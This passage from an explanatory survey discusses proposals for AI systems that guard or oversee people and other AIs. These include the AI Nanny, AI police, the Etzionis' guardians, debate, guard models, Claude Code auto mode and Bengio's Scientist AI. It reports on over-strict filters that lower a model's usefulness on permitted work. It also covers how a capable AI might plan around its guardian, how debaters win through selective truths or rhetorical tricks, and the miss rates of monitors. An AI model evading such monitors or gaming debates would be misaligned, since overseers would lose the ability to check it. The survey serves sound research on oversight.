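The first two goals are the main difference between the Nanny and Friendly AI. A system that keeps rewriting itself may lose its original aims, so the Nanny would hardly rewrite itself. The third goal makes its rule temporary, although power would pass to another machine rather than back to people. Humanity would have up to two centuries to work out what that machine should be like.

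Goertzel disliked his own conclusion. He described himself as a rebel who hated bosses, and agreed with critics that the Nanny was "odious". But he thought government was odious too, and believed that people needed both.

### Testing the argument

Goertzel based his case on five premises, the first four factual and the last a value judgement:

1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
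2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would predictably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

He concluded that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea, because it would buy time.

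Drexler had already made a strong case for the first premise. If one country stops its research, another takes the lead. A worldwide ban needs a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, but ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, and inspectors can't easily find software. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, also judged a ban unworkable without a powerful global government. They did identify chip factories as a bottleneck, since the world then had only around 200 and each cost billions of dollars. Closing them might slow AI drastically, although the world might already have enough chips to build a dangerous system.

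But installing a Nanny would be at least as hard politically as banning research. Goertzel accepted that it would take either one party acting without everybody else's permission or more cooperation between powerful governments than existed. Governments that could agree to give a machine control of the world could presumably agree to ban some research. Goertzel's best reply would be that a ban fails as soon as one government changes its mind, whereas governments would have to agree to a Nanny only once. But they could never withdraw that agreement, which is also a reason for them to refuse.

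Biology provides good evidence for the second premise. Foresight Institute's chapter describes how two laboratories in 2011 identified a variant of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and notes that making DNA is becoming cheaper. But the premise leaves out improvements in defence, such as the COVID-19 vaccine, which the same chapter says scientists designed within days. Greater power to do harm need not lead to more harm if defences improve as quickly, which is one reason Buterin would rather protect targets than hunt for attackers.

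The third premise is also more convincing for some technologies than for others. A nuclear test is large and easy to detect, and ordinary people have no reason to trade in uranium. Dangerous biological work can be done in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment, and the Foresight Institute points out that nobody has the means to monitor compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Goertzel himself weakened the premise when he answered critics who said worldwide surveillance was too hard to build. He replied that the technology was advancing quickly anyway, and cited the writer David Brin's argument that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. If so, humans with better instruments might be able to do the monitoring without putting a machine in charge.

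Few people would reject the fifth premise, but it is not clear that the Nanny satisfies it. Goertzel called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary and suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remained unsolved. A few renewals would amount to the very long restraint he wanted to avoid. His terms are also inconsistent. The goal requires a handover "within" 200 years, which would allow an early one, but when asked about a solution that arrived after 20 years, Goertzel agreed that people would have to wait another 180 and recommended patience.

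Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion needs a sixth, that the Nanny is less dangerous than a world without it. Goertzel recognised that this comparison was the real issue, and he wanted people to gain experience with the machine before giving it too much power. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might still discover a fatal flaw after it had taken control, when nobody could undo the mistake.

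### Whether a limited guardian is easier to build

Critics of the AI Nanny have focused on the fourth premise. According to the online forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If they are right, building a Nanny first would save little work.

Goertzel's list of goals shows why the objection is strong. To abolish involuntary death, the Nanny must tell when a person's wish to die is genuine. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, it must predict their opinions about events that have not happened. These are questions about human values, and a Friendly AI would face them too. If the Nanny got one of them wrong, its mistake would affect everyone, while a personal assistant's mistake might only annoy its owner.

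Goertzel had already answered a stronger objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. He found this "wholly implausible" because nobody knew how to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrote itself, and because creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involved unavoidable uncertainty. He thought the Nanny was only a very difficult engineering project.

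Goertzel's reply answers the claim he was addressing, but only partly answers Muehlhauser and Salamon. Restricting self-modification removes one large problem, keeping goals stable, but it does not help anyone state the goals correctly. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution" and relied on the Nanny being open to correction, while admitting that it might misinterpret the instruction to be open as well. Since the Nanny would already be more intelligent than its makers and in control of the world's robots, they could not count on correcting it by trial and error. Muehlhauser and Salamon have the better argument on safety, which was the point of the objection.

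The fourth premise also depended on what kind of AI would arrive first. Goertzel expected systems with explicitly written goals, like OpenCog, which he was working on. He acknowledged that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if it closely copied the human brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Language models do not copy the brain, but their developers shape them by training instead of writing out their goals, so AI developers now usually face the difficulty he set aside.

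### Turchin's AI police

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, agreed with Goertzel that the world needed a temporary way to stop people from creating dangerous AI, but thought Goertzel's Nanny would itself be hard to control. To avoid this problem, he proposed replacing the superintelligence with narrow AI, meaning systems that can perform only particular tasks, such as recognising faces or predicting crimes.

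In the first stage of the plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. In the second, the superpower extends surveillance to everyone who might build an unauthorised general AI, so that its "AI police" can predict what they will do and stop them in advance. Turchin saw an early example in China's use of similar but more limited technology against ordinary crime.

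This largely answers Muehlhauser and Salamon, because a program that looks for suspicious purchases of computer chips does not need a theory of human values, and its operators can switch it off. But the plan gives up most of what made the Nanny attractive. The AI police would not cure diseases or end scarcity. They also would not have the Nanny's goal of respecting a strong majority, so any such restraint would have to come from the people who ran them.

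The plan's greatest weakness is the people who would control the AI. Goertzel, like Yudkowsky, argued that power corrupts humans because of human psychology and that an AI need not have the same flaw. That argument doesn't help Turchin's version, in which an intelligence service holds the power. Turchin and colleagues also warned in their survey that treating the first advanced AI as a means of taking over the world would encourage countries to militarise AI. They expected little support for a world authority with the weapons to destroy AI laboratories unless a spectacular accident came first, such as a virus that hijacked hundreds of airliners and crashed them into nuclear power plants.

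A narrow system might also fail to detect work on general AI. It can learn to recognise activities that its designers have described or that resemble past cases, but a new route to general AI might look like ordinary programming. Drexler thought no ban could draw a clear line for the same reason. The police would then need either a more intelligent system, which brings back the original problem, or powers to stop much harmless research.

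### When the guardian blocks a discovery that people want

Suppose a laboratory develops microscopic machines that repair ageing cells and copy themselves inside the body. Eighty per cent of humanity wants the treatment. The Nanny calculates that a competent chemist could alter the machines to destroy cells instead, and that such an attack could kill billions.

The Nanny's goal of abolishing disease and involuntary death now favours releasing the treatment, while its goal of preventing threatening technology favours blocking it. Goertzel's wording about the majority's wishes does not settle the conflict, because it can be read in two ways. If people need only know about the ban, they would oppose it, and the Nanny should allow the treatment even though many of them may die as a result. If they must also know the reasons for the ban, the Nanny has to predict what they would think if they knew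 everything it knows. The second reading is more sensible but hardly restrains the Nanny, which could approve almost any ban by predicting that informed people would agree. It also could not safely test that prediction, because a full explanation might teach people how to make the weapon.

Weld and Etzioni ranked their softbot's constraints, so it would be clear which rule came first. Goertzel's sketch of the Nanny includes "strong" inhibitions and mandates but does not rank them. People could tell the Nanny that it had misread its goals, but the Nanny itself would judge their argument, and they could not appeal to a higher authority.

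Sometimes a compromise would be possible. Drexler suggested developing dangerous molecular machines in sealed laboratories, and the Nanny could similarly offer the treatment in secure clinics without releasing the design. This would work if people could get the benefit without getting the means of attack.

It does not work if the discovery is a design for a more intelligent AI. The Nanny must eventually hand power to such a system, but it must also prevent any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals, which includes every possible successor. When critics asked how the Nanny would detect a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison explains how the Nanny might keep track of human inventors, but not how it could judge whether a mind smarter than its own was safe to put in charge.

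The Sysop would instead let people have the cell-repair machines and step in only when somebody tried to misuse them. This respects the majority's wishes but requires a guardian powerful enough to stop misuse in time, wherever it happens. The AI police would leave the decision to officials. Officials may be slower and less well informed than a Nanny, but voters in a democracy can replace them.

### The dispute of November 2026

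In November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over whether people should hand decisions to a superior machine. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February for turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

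Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human control. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control and that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the charge the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. In his view, Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also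 accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Those remarks are compatible with his denial if "life-critical cases" means tasks like driving. The AI Nanny is clearly the kind of system he rejects, since it would sacrifice self-determination for security. Amodei shares Goertzel's concern about AI that improves too quickly for humans to control, but he wants human supervisors to hold it back. His distinction is harder to apply to a system that only monitors laboratories for dangerous research. Monitoring is a task, but a system that can also shut a laboratory down is deciding what people may discover.

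## AI systems that check other AI systems

Most of the AI programs that need watching do ordinary work, such as approving loans, recommending treatments and steering cars, and somebody has to make sure that they obey the law. In 2016 Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed giving much of that job to other programs, which they called AI Guardians. These would be numerous and specialised, with no single system in charge. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* lists the kinds they had in mind, and *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) works through the legal problems.

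### Why people cannot do the checking alone

Suppose that African American customers sue a bank for refusing them loans, and show that white customers with similar credit scores received loans. The bank replies that a program has made these decisions for three years, and that the bank told the supplier not to use race or any substitute for it, such as a zip code. The law punishes deliberate offences more harshly, so the court needs to know whether somebody programmed it to use race anyway or it derived a substitute from the data. In the Etzionis' account, an expert witness could not tell the court, because nobody can determine this from the code and the program has kept no record of its steps.

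They gave three reasons why human inspectors need help. The first is that these systems keep learning after their release and may stray from their programmers' guidelines. A self-driving car that passes an inspection may later learn to speed by watching other drivers, so one test before it goes on the road is not enough.

Their second reason is opacity. Citing the sociologist Jenna Burrell, they distinguished algorithms that a company or government keeps secret, algorithms that the public lacks the training to understand, and algorithms so large that even their programmers cannot follow them. A court can order the disclosure of a secret algorithm, and an expert can make up for the public's lack of training, but even an expert with full access cannot follow an algorithm of the third kind.

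The third reason is autonomy, since the systems make many choices without asking anyone. Automatic emergency brakes were already doing this in 2016, and drivers complained that their cars stopped suddenly for no reason or kept going straight when they tried to steer away.

These reasons show that inspectors need tools, but not that the tools must always be AI. A statistician with the bank's files could compare approval rates for similar customers and establish that the program discriminates. The case for AI is strongest where decisions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to review. The Etzionis added that a guardian would need a tiny fraction of the time a human needs, and would respect privacy better because it has no interests of its own. The privacy claim is weaker, since whoever operates the guardian has interests.

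### Five kinds of guardian

The Etzionis described five kinds of AI Guardian:

- Interrogators find out why something happened. A company whose newly bought drones keep crashing could use one to learn whether the cause was sabotage, a design flaw or the drones' own AI. If a bank's program called in a cancer patient's loan, an interrogator could determine whether it had used stolen hospital records or had guessed the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements.
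- Auditors review a system's decisions. Hospitals use a system named APACHE to help choose treatments in intensive care, and doctors who fear lawsuits may hesitate to go against it. An auditor could check its advice. Another could find out whether financial planning software steers customers towards investments that benefit its developers.
- Monitors work alongside a system while it runs. One would ride in a self-driving car and make sure that what the car learns does not lead it to break the law.
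- Enforcers act when warnings fail. The one that could suspend a military contractor's clearance might instead alert the contractor's clients. The Etzionis expected such cases to be rare.
- Ethics bots infer a person's moral preferences from what that person has done, using public information and the person's own computers, and then instruct the person's other machines. One might tell a financial program to buy only shares in socially responsible companies and to make a yearly donation to the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

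Only the ethics bot takes instructions from the user. The Etzionis justified this by dividing a community's values into two groups. Some, such as the bans on murder and theft, are important enough that the community enforces them by law. The other guardians help uphold the law, and a driver who could tell the car's monitor to tolerate speeding would in effect have no monitor. The community leaves other matters to each person, such as whether to donate an organ, give to charity or volunteer. No owner, programmer or government has a right to decide these matters, so the ethics bot should follow the user.

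The division is clear, but the bot's method may not suit it. A person who gives nothing to charity because of heavy debts leaves the same record as one who disapproves of charity. A bot that learns from past conduct could also hold people to habits they would like to change.

Users may disagree with the other guardians too. Passengers in a self-driving car might want to stop and help people trapped in a burning vehicle, or to speed to a hospital, but a drunk passenger might also want to speed. Etzioni and Etzioni suggested letting passengers override the car while a program assesses each override. If a passenger used the override to drive dangerously, the program would pull the car over.

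### Whether a guardian must be cleverer than what it guards

The Etzionis' comparison with a circuit breaker works well for faults that are simple and do not adapt. A breaker cuts the supply when the current gets too high. The current in an overloaded circuit always shows the overload, and the circuit does not adapt to being cut off. The comparison holds nearly as well for a monitor that checks a car's speed. Even if the driving software is vastly more complicated than the monitor, the monitor can detect that the car is travelling at 70 where the limit is 50. It does need its own speedometer, because if it relied on the driving software's figures, an error in them would affect both systems.

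How sophisticated a guardian must be depends on the question it has to answer as well as the system it checks. A simple guardian could detect that the bank's loan program treats similar customers differently. To find out why, a more sophisticated guardian would have to analyze how thousands of variables combine to act as a proxy for race.

The comparison with a circuit breaker fails when the guarded system can reason about its guardian, because a capable AI might predict what the guardian will flag and plan around it. The hard part of the problem is then meeting the Etzionis' condition that the guardian must not be outwitted. They partly conceded this in *Keeping AI Legal*, writing that guardians would have to become smarter as operational systems improved. They added that human intelligence was unlikely to keep pace, so people might have little choice but to use AI to check AI.

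The researchers behind *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) put this race into numbers. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard and an opponent they named Houdini, and gave both players Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The Guard usually wins when the gap in ability is small and usually loses when Houdini is far ahead. One remedy is to climb the gap in steps, with each Guard overseeing a system only slightly stronger than itself. But every step must succeed, so if the chances of success are p₁ to pₙ, the chance for the whole chain is:

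p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a Guard has a 40 per cent chance of successfully overseeing a much stronger system directly. Three smaller steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would raise the overall chance to 51 per cent, but at 70 per cent each they would lower it to 34 per cent. The researchers found that extra steps helped as the gap grew, except in games where Houdini had the advantage even against a Guard of equal rating. In those games, a single step appeared best.

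A guard weaker than the AI system it checks still has some advantages. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The guard can look only at the system's actions and ignore what the system says about them. The guard's makers can also use another AI, as capable as the system being checked, to look for flaws. Later designs have used all three approaches.

### Who guards the guardians

*Keeping AI Legal* offers "no new answer" to the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guardians. The Etzionis fell back on giving humans the final say and an off switch, reasoning that the people who build and use AI are responsible for it.

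An off switch is useful against a guardian that obviously misbehaves, and would have made Williamson's humanoids much less frightening. It offers little protection against a guardian that misses things without anyone noticing, because nobody has a reason to press it. The Etzionis' argument began with the premise that people cannot see what operational systems are doing, and the person at the switch may know little beyond what the guardian reports.

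Using the switch can also mean giving up the system being monitored. Etzioni and Etzioni explained in a footnote that drivers could not turn off the monitor and keep driving, but could escape it by not using the car. This prevents drivers from turning off the monitor to evade the law, and it is reasonable for a car, which can stand idle. But a hospital that lost confidence in the auditor of its intensive care system might not be able to stop using the system while patients depended on it.

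It also matters which humans have the final say. A bank that profits from a biased loan program is a poor choice to control that program's auditor. The Etzionis expected courts and law enforcement to use some guardians of their own. That would help, but they did not say who should prevail if a court's guardian disagreed with an owner's.

### Debate between two AI systems

In a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Oren Etzioni said that AI guardians were "very much a vision at this point". OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making two equally capable systems check each other during training so that people could judge AI systems more capable than themselves.

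Both systems receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems advising a person on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The human might have chosen wrongly if the debate had stopped earlier, but never has to compare every feature of both places. The debate follows a single line of argument until one side has no reply. Similarly, a beginner who could not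 judge a Go champion's moves can still count the score at the end of the game.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to show how far this could extend the range of questions that a judge limited to quick tests can settle.

- H(q): the judge answers alone.
- ∃x H(q, x): there is an answer x that the judge can check and accept.
- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): there is an answer x that the judge accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises.

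Each further exchange adds another layer. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She must state how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts will be false. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice has to divide it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

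The 2018 proof assumed that the honest debater could carry out extremely long calculations and that the system under discussion involved no randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed both assumptions. In its version, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more.

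In the first, much simpler experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and a judge program saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. But a debater could not lie about a pixel, because the judge saw it directly. Irving and colleagues stressed that debate needs evidence of this kind, but most human arguments also depend on how people interpret the evidence.

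Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person read a debate about a detective story in which one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding, a logical fallacy or a return to its initial account of the case. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

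The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result does not show the effect of average rhetoric. That selection resembles training, however, because a system rewarded for winning will also keep the tricks that work. Even an accurate verdict has limits. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that a debater can win honestly and still pursue a hidden aim by choosing which true statements to make.

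### Guard models

Unlike debate, which is mainly a way to train an AI, a guard model works beside a finished AI and screens the messages it receives or sends. The Etzionis had suggested that researchers collect examples of legal and ethical problems, label them with the desired outcomes and let programs learn from them. Companies later built guard models in much the same way. In March 2023, when more than 1,000 technology executives and researchers called for a pause in advanced AI development, *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023) in Issues in Science and Technology reminded readers of the Etzionis' proposal. Later that year, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that compared a message with a list of hazards and classified it as safe or unsafe.

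Other developers added languages and finer distinctions. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. The company Astroware AI took a different approach to training data, which it describes in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). It began with a constitution, a written set of rules about harmful and harmless requests, and trained its model in these steps:

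1. Astroware divided 46 policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, into 2,940 subcategories.
2. Language models wrote example requests for the subcategories, imitating the style of real messages.
3. For every harmful subcategory, they also wrote harmless requests on the same topic and with similar words. A request for an email that steals bank passwords, for instance, might have as its partner a request for help in recognising one.
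4. Astroware produced versions in 46 languages on both sides of the line, so that the model would not treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of danger.
5. It then trained small existing language models to read a request and return a verdict and a category. The full collection, including the examples it set aside for testing, has about 1.26 million entries.

The paired requests matter most, because a guard that learns to react to the word "bomb" will also block requests from historians and worried parents.

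On seven public tests, the smaller version of HaloGuard missed 9.5 per cent of harmful requests and raised false alarms on 4.3 per cent of harmless ones. It has 0.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This is about a tenth the size of the leading open guards, so it takes correspondingly less computing power to run. A version with 4 billion parameters lowered false alarms to 3.5 per cent but did little to reduce missed harmful requests. Astroware did the testing itself, and attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests.

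These rates are less impressive when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are harmful. The smaller HaloGuard would catch about 90 of them and miss about 10, but it would also stop about 426 of the 9,900 harmless messages. More than four in five of the messages it stopped would be harmless. Real traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because test sets contain many borderline requests, but even a low rate means many false alarms when nearly all messages are harmless.

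Results like these support the Etzionis on intelligence, at least for test questions that do not adapt. HaloGuard's smaller version had a better average score than guards more than 30 times its size. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by the makers of two other guards, reports a similar result from comparing them with four public models. It uses the F1 score, which combines how much harm a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In English, Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 13 to 15 points below a guard with 4 billion. But it raised the fewest false alarms, on 6.8 per cent of harmless items, compared with 17.8 to 29.2 per cent for three of its competitors.

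### The price of the laboratories' own guards

AI laboratories also build guards for their own models. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which inspired HaloGuard, screened questions and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worked well, but Anthropic reported that they raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

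*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both drawbacks. Its guard reads each answer together with the question, since an answer may look harmless on its own. The first check is a probe, a small formula that looks for signs of harm in the numbers Claude already computes while writing, so it needs very little extra computing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier that reads everything, though like any defence it can still fail under attack.

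A guard can also make the model behind it less useful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that it had the same hacking abilities as a model Anthropic had kept from the general public. Independent testers ran into the filters immediately. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on a set of graduate science exam questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent with the safeguards on. Answering such questions is a legitimate use of the model, and the safeguards made it worse at this.

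By default, Anthropic's Fable models pass a flagged message to a less capable model rather than refusing it. An Anthropic help page explains how users can have the conversation pause instead. Passing the message on makes a false alarm less annoying than a refusal would, but the user still gets a weaker answer.

### Guards for AI agents

AI agents run commands as well as write text, so a guard has to check both. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve each risky step. Its newer "auto mode" gives that job to another language model, which is very close to what the Etzionis meant by a monitor.

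Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder go ahead at once. For most other actions, the guard first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the decision is to block, the guard reviews the action again, reasoning at length. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, this second review reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent.

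The guard reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the guard into a bad decision. A less capable model can serve as the guard because it doesn't have to rebut the agent's arguments.

The guard still missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not obviously agreed to overwriting the project's history. Catching this kind of error requires comparing the action with what the user wanted, which no circuit breaker could do.

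Human reviewers did much worse than the guard in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. One approval request partway through each session contained a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the guard would have stopped it 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had less at stake than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but real users also approve 97 per cent of requests.

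This supports the Etzionis' conclusion because a program does not get tired, a reason they mentioned only in passing. It also weakens their answer to who guards the guardians, because people may have the final say but give it without looking. Anthropic uses human authority more sparingly. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to asking its user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

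The guard's performance depends heavily on the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with 128 scenarios, many deliberately vague, in which auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Some of these actions never reached the guard because auto mode allows their types without a check. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with human checks, so the figure is uncertain, but it is a reason not to apply the 89 per cent for clearly dangerous commands to unclear ones.

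Businesses now buy similar products under the name "guardian agents". The research firm Gartner (2025) sorts them into reviewers, which check what an AI produces; monitors, which track its actions for later follow-up; and protectors, which change or block its actions while it works. Gartner forecast that they would make up 10 to 15 per cent of the market for AI agents by 2030. Its analyst Avivah Litan gave much the same reason for using them as the Etzionis did, that "humans cannot keep up" with agents communicating at great speed. Gartner sells advice on such purchases, and its forecast does not show that the products work.

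Gartner's three types correspond roughly to auditors, monitors and enforcers, but none corresponds to the ethics bot. The buyers are companies that want their agents to follow company goals, so a guardian agent that sided with the companies' customers would be hard to sell to them.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The guards described so far are themselves language models and may share the faults of the systems they check. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop a different kind of guard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes this guard, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

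Most AI companies are trying to build agents, and current training methods may leave an agent misaligned, for instance with the aim of preserving itself. The Scientist AI would have no such aims. According to LawZero, a system can understand events without preferring any outcome, much as a scientific theory describes the world without prescribing how it should be.

The system could help researchers directly, but it could also serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) explains that it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block actions that are too risky. In symbols, it would block action a in situation s if

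P(harm | a, s) > t

where t is the highest risk that people are willing to accept.

Someone still has to define harm, as Weld and Etzioni had to for their softbot, and choose t, the highest risk of harm the guardrail allows for a single action. Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. If t is 1 per cent and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that each carry a 0.5 per cent risk, the guardrail allows every action, but the chance of at least one harmful result is over 99 per cent. To limit the total risk, the guardrail would have to estimate the risk of whole plans, or t would have to be extremely small.

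Bengio proposes a guard with no goals of its own, which would therefore have no reason to deceive the people who rely on it. This is a more ambitious answer to who guards the guardians than an off switch. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* reports that his organisation aims for guardrails at least as intelligent and capable as the models they monitor. This agrees with the Etzionis' later view that guardians must improve along with operational systems. It also makes the guard expensive to build, and LawZero began with about $30 million.

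Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had once felt "desperate" about the risks of AI but was now very confident that people could build systems without hidden goals. In July 2026 his team published a mathematical argument for the safety of a predictor without hidden goals, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a formal safety case. A mathematical argument can show what follows if training produces an honest predictor, but experiments are needed to find out whether real training does so.

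In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio also discussed research that would turn the predictor into a capable agent while keeping its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may come too late because the leading companies are moving so fast and spending so much. Extending the approach to agents might help it compete with those companies, but it would also remove the simplest reason to trust the guard, which is that it only makes predictions.

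## The loyal adviser, from commercial manipulation to persuasive AI

Bengio wants a guard that people can trust because it has no aims of its own. An assistant that advises people raises another problem, because its maker has aims. A loyal assistant serves its user's interests rather than those of its maker, an advertiser or another third party. A travel assistant that recommends whichever hotel pays the largest commission isn't loyal, even if it is accurate and safe.

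Interest in loyal assistants grew out of a dispute about social media. In 2016 legal scholars worried about companies that knew a lot about their users and sold access to their attention, and an assistant on the user's side seemed like a remedy. By 2021 several AI researchers thought the assistant might become the more dangerous persuader, since people would trust it more than they trust any advertisement.

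### Harari's antivirus for the brain

In a conversation that WIRED released in October 2018, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said people needed "an antivirus for the brain". He was talking to Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's editor, and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who had become a critic of technology built to hold people's attention.

In the transcript of Thompson's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, Harris compares watching YouTube to playing chess against a supercomputer. Someone opens a video after lunch, intending to watch only that one, and notices three hours later how much time has passed. The viewer can see a few moves ahead, but the recommendation software has learned from two billion other people what keeps a person watching. Harari adds that such software only has to understand people better than they understand themselves, not perfectly.

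He gave an example from his own life. He realised he was gay at 21, but a program that tracked his eyes could have worked it out when he was 14. If Coca-Cola had owned that program and Pepsi had not, Coca-Cola could have shown him a commercial with a shirtless man, and he would have bought Coke the next morning, thinking the choice was his own.

Harari's remedy was an "AI sidekick" that would use the same technology for its owner's benefit. It would monitor everything the owner read and wrote, 24 hours a day, and learn the owner's weaknesses to protect them from being exploited. If the owner could not stop watching funny cat videos, the sidekick would block the videos and report that somebody had just tried to hack him. If he was ready to believe any story against Donald Trump, it would guard him against that bias too.

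The comparison with antivirus software is imperfect because hardly anyone wants a computer virus, whereas the cat lover chose to click on the video. Thompson asked how the AI would tell a weakness from something the person genuinely liked. Harris replied that designers needed a richer philosophical framework. He would rather have an 80-year-old child psychologist than a 22-year-old engineer think about what a teenage girl watching a diet video should see next. The psychologist would probably choose better, but the girl would still have no say in the choice.

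In TechTalks' *Can AI assistants protect you against malicious AI?*, the technology writer Ben Dickson tested the proposal against the AI of the time. He first pointed out that no company had complete data on anyone's life, since Google could not see what people did on Facebook and neither company could see what they bought on Amazon. A sidekick that also followed its owner's reactions offline would need a smartwatch and eye-tracking headgear. Rich people could afford these, but Dickson thought poorer people with cheap phones were more at risk. Harris shared this worry and wanted phones and platforms themselves to take on the sidekick's duty.

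Dickson then asked who could be trusted to hold the data. Google, Facebook and Amazon had poor records of putting users first. A government might use the data for surveillance, and a subscription service would make the sidekick even more expensive. The question of trust is his most serious objection, because a manipulator would want to steal a list of someone's weaknesses. Buterin's later proposal would keep such data on the user's device, which makes theft harder but does not guarantee the software is loyal.

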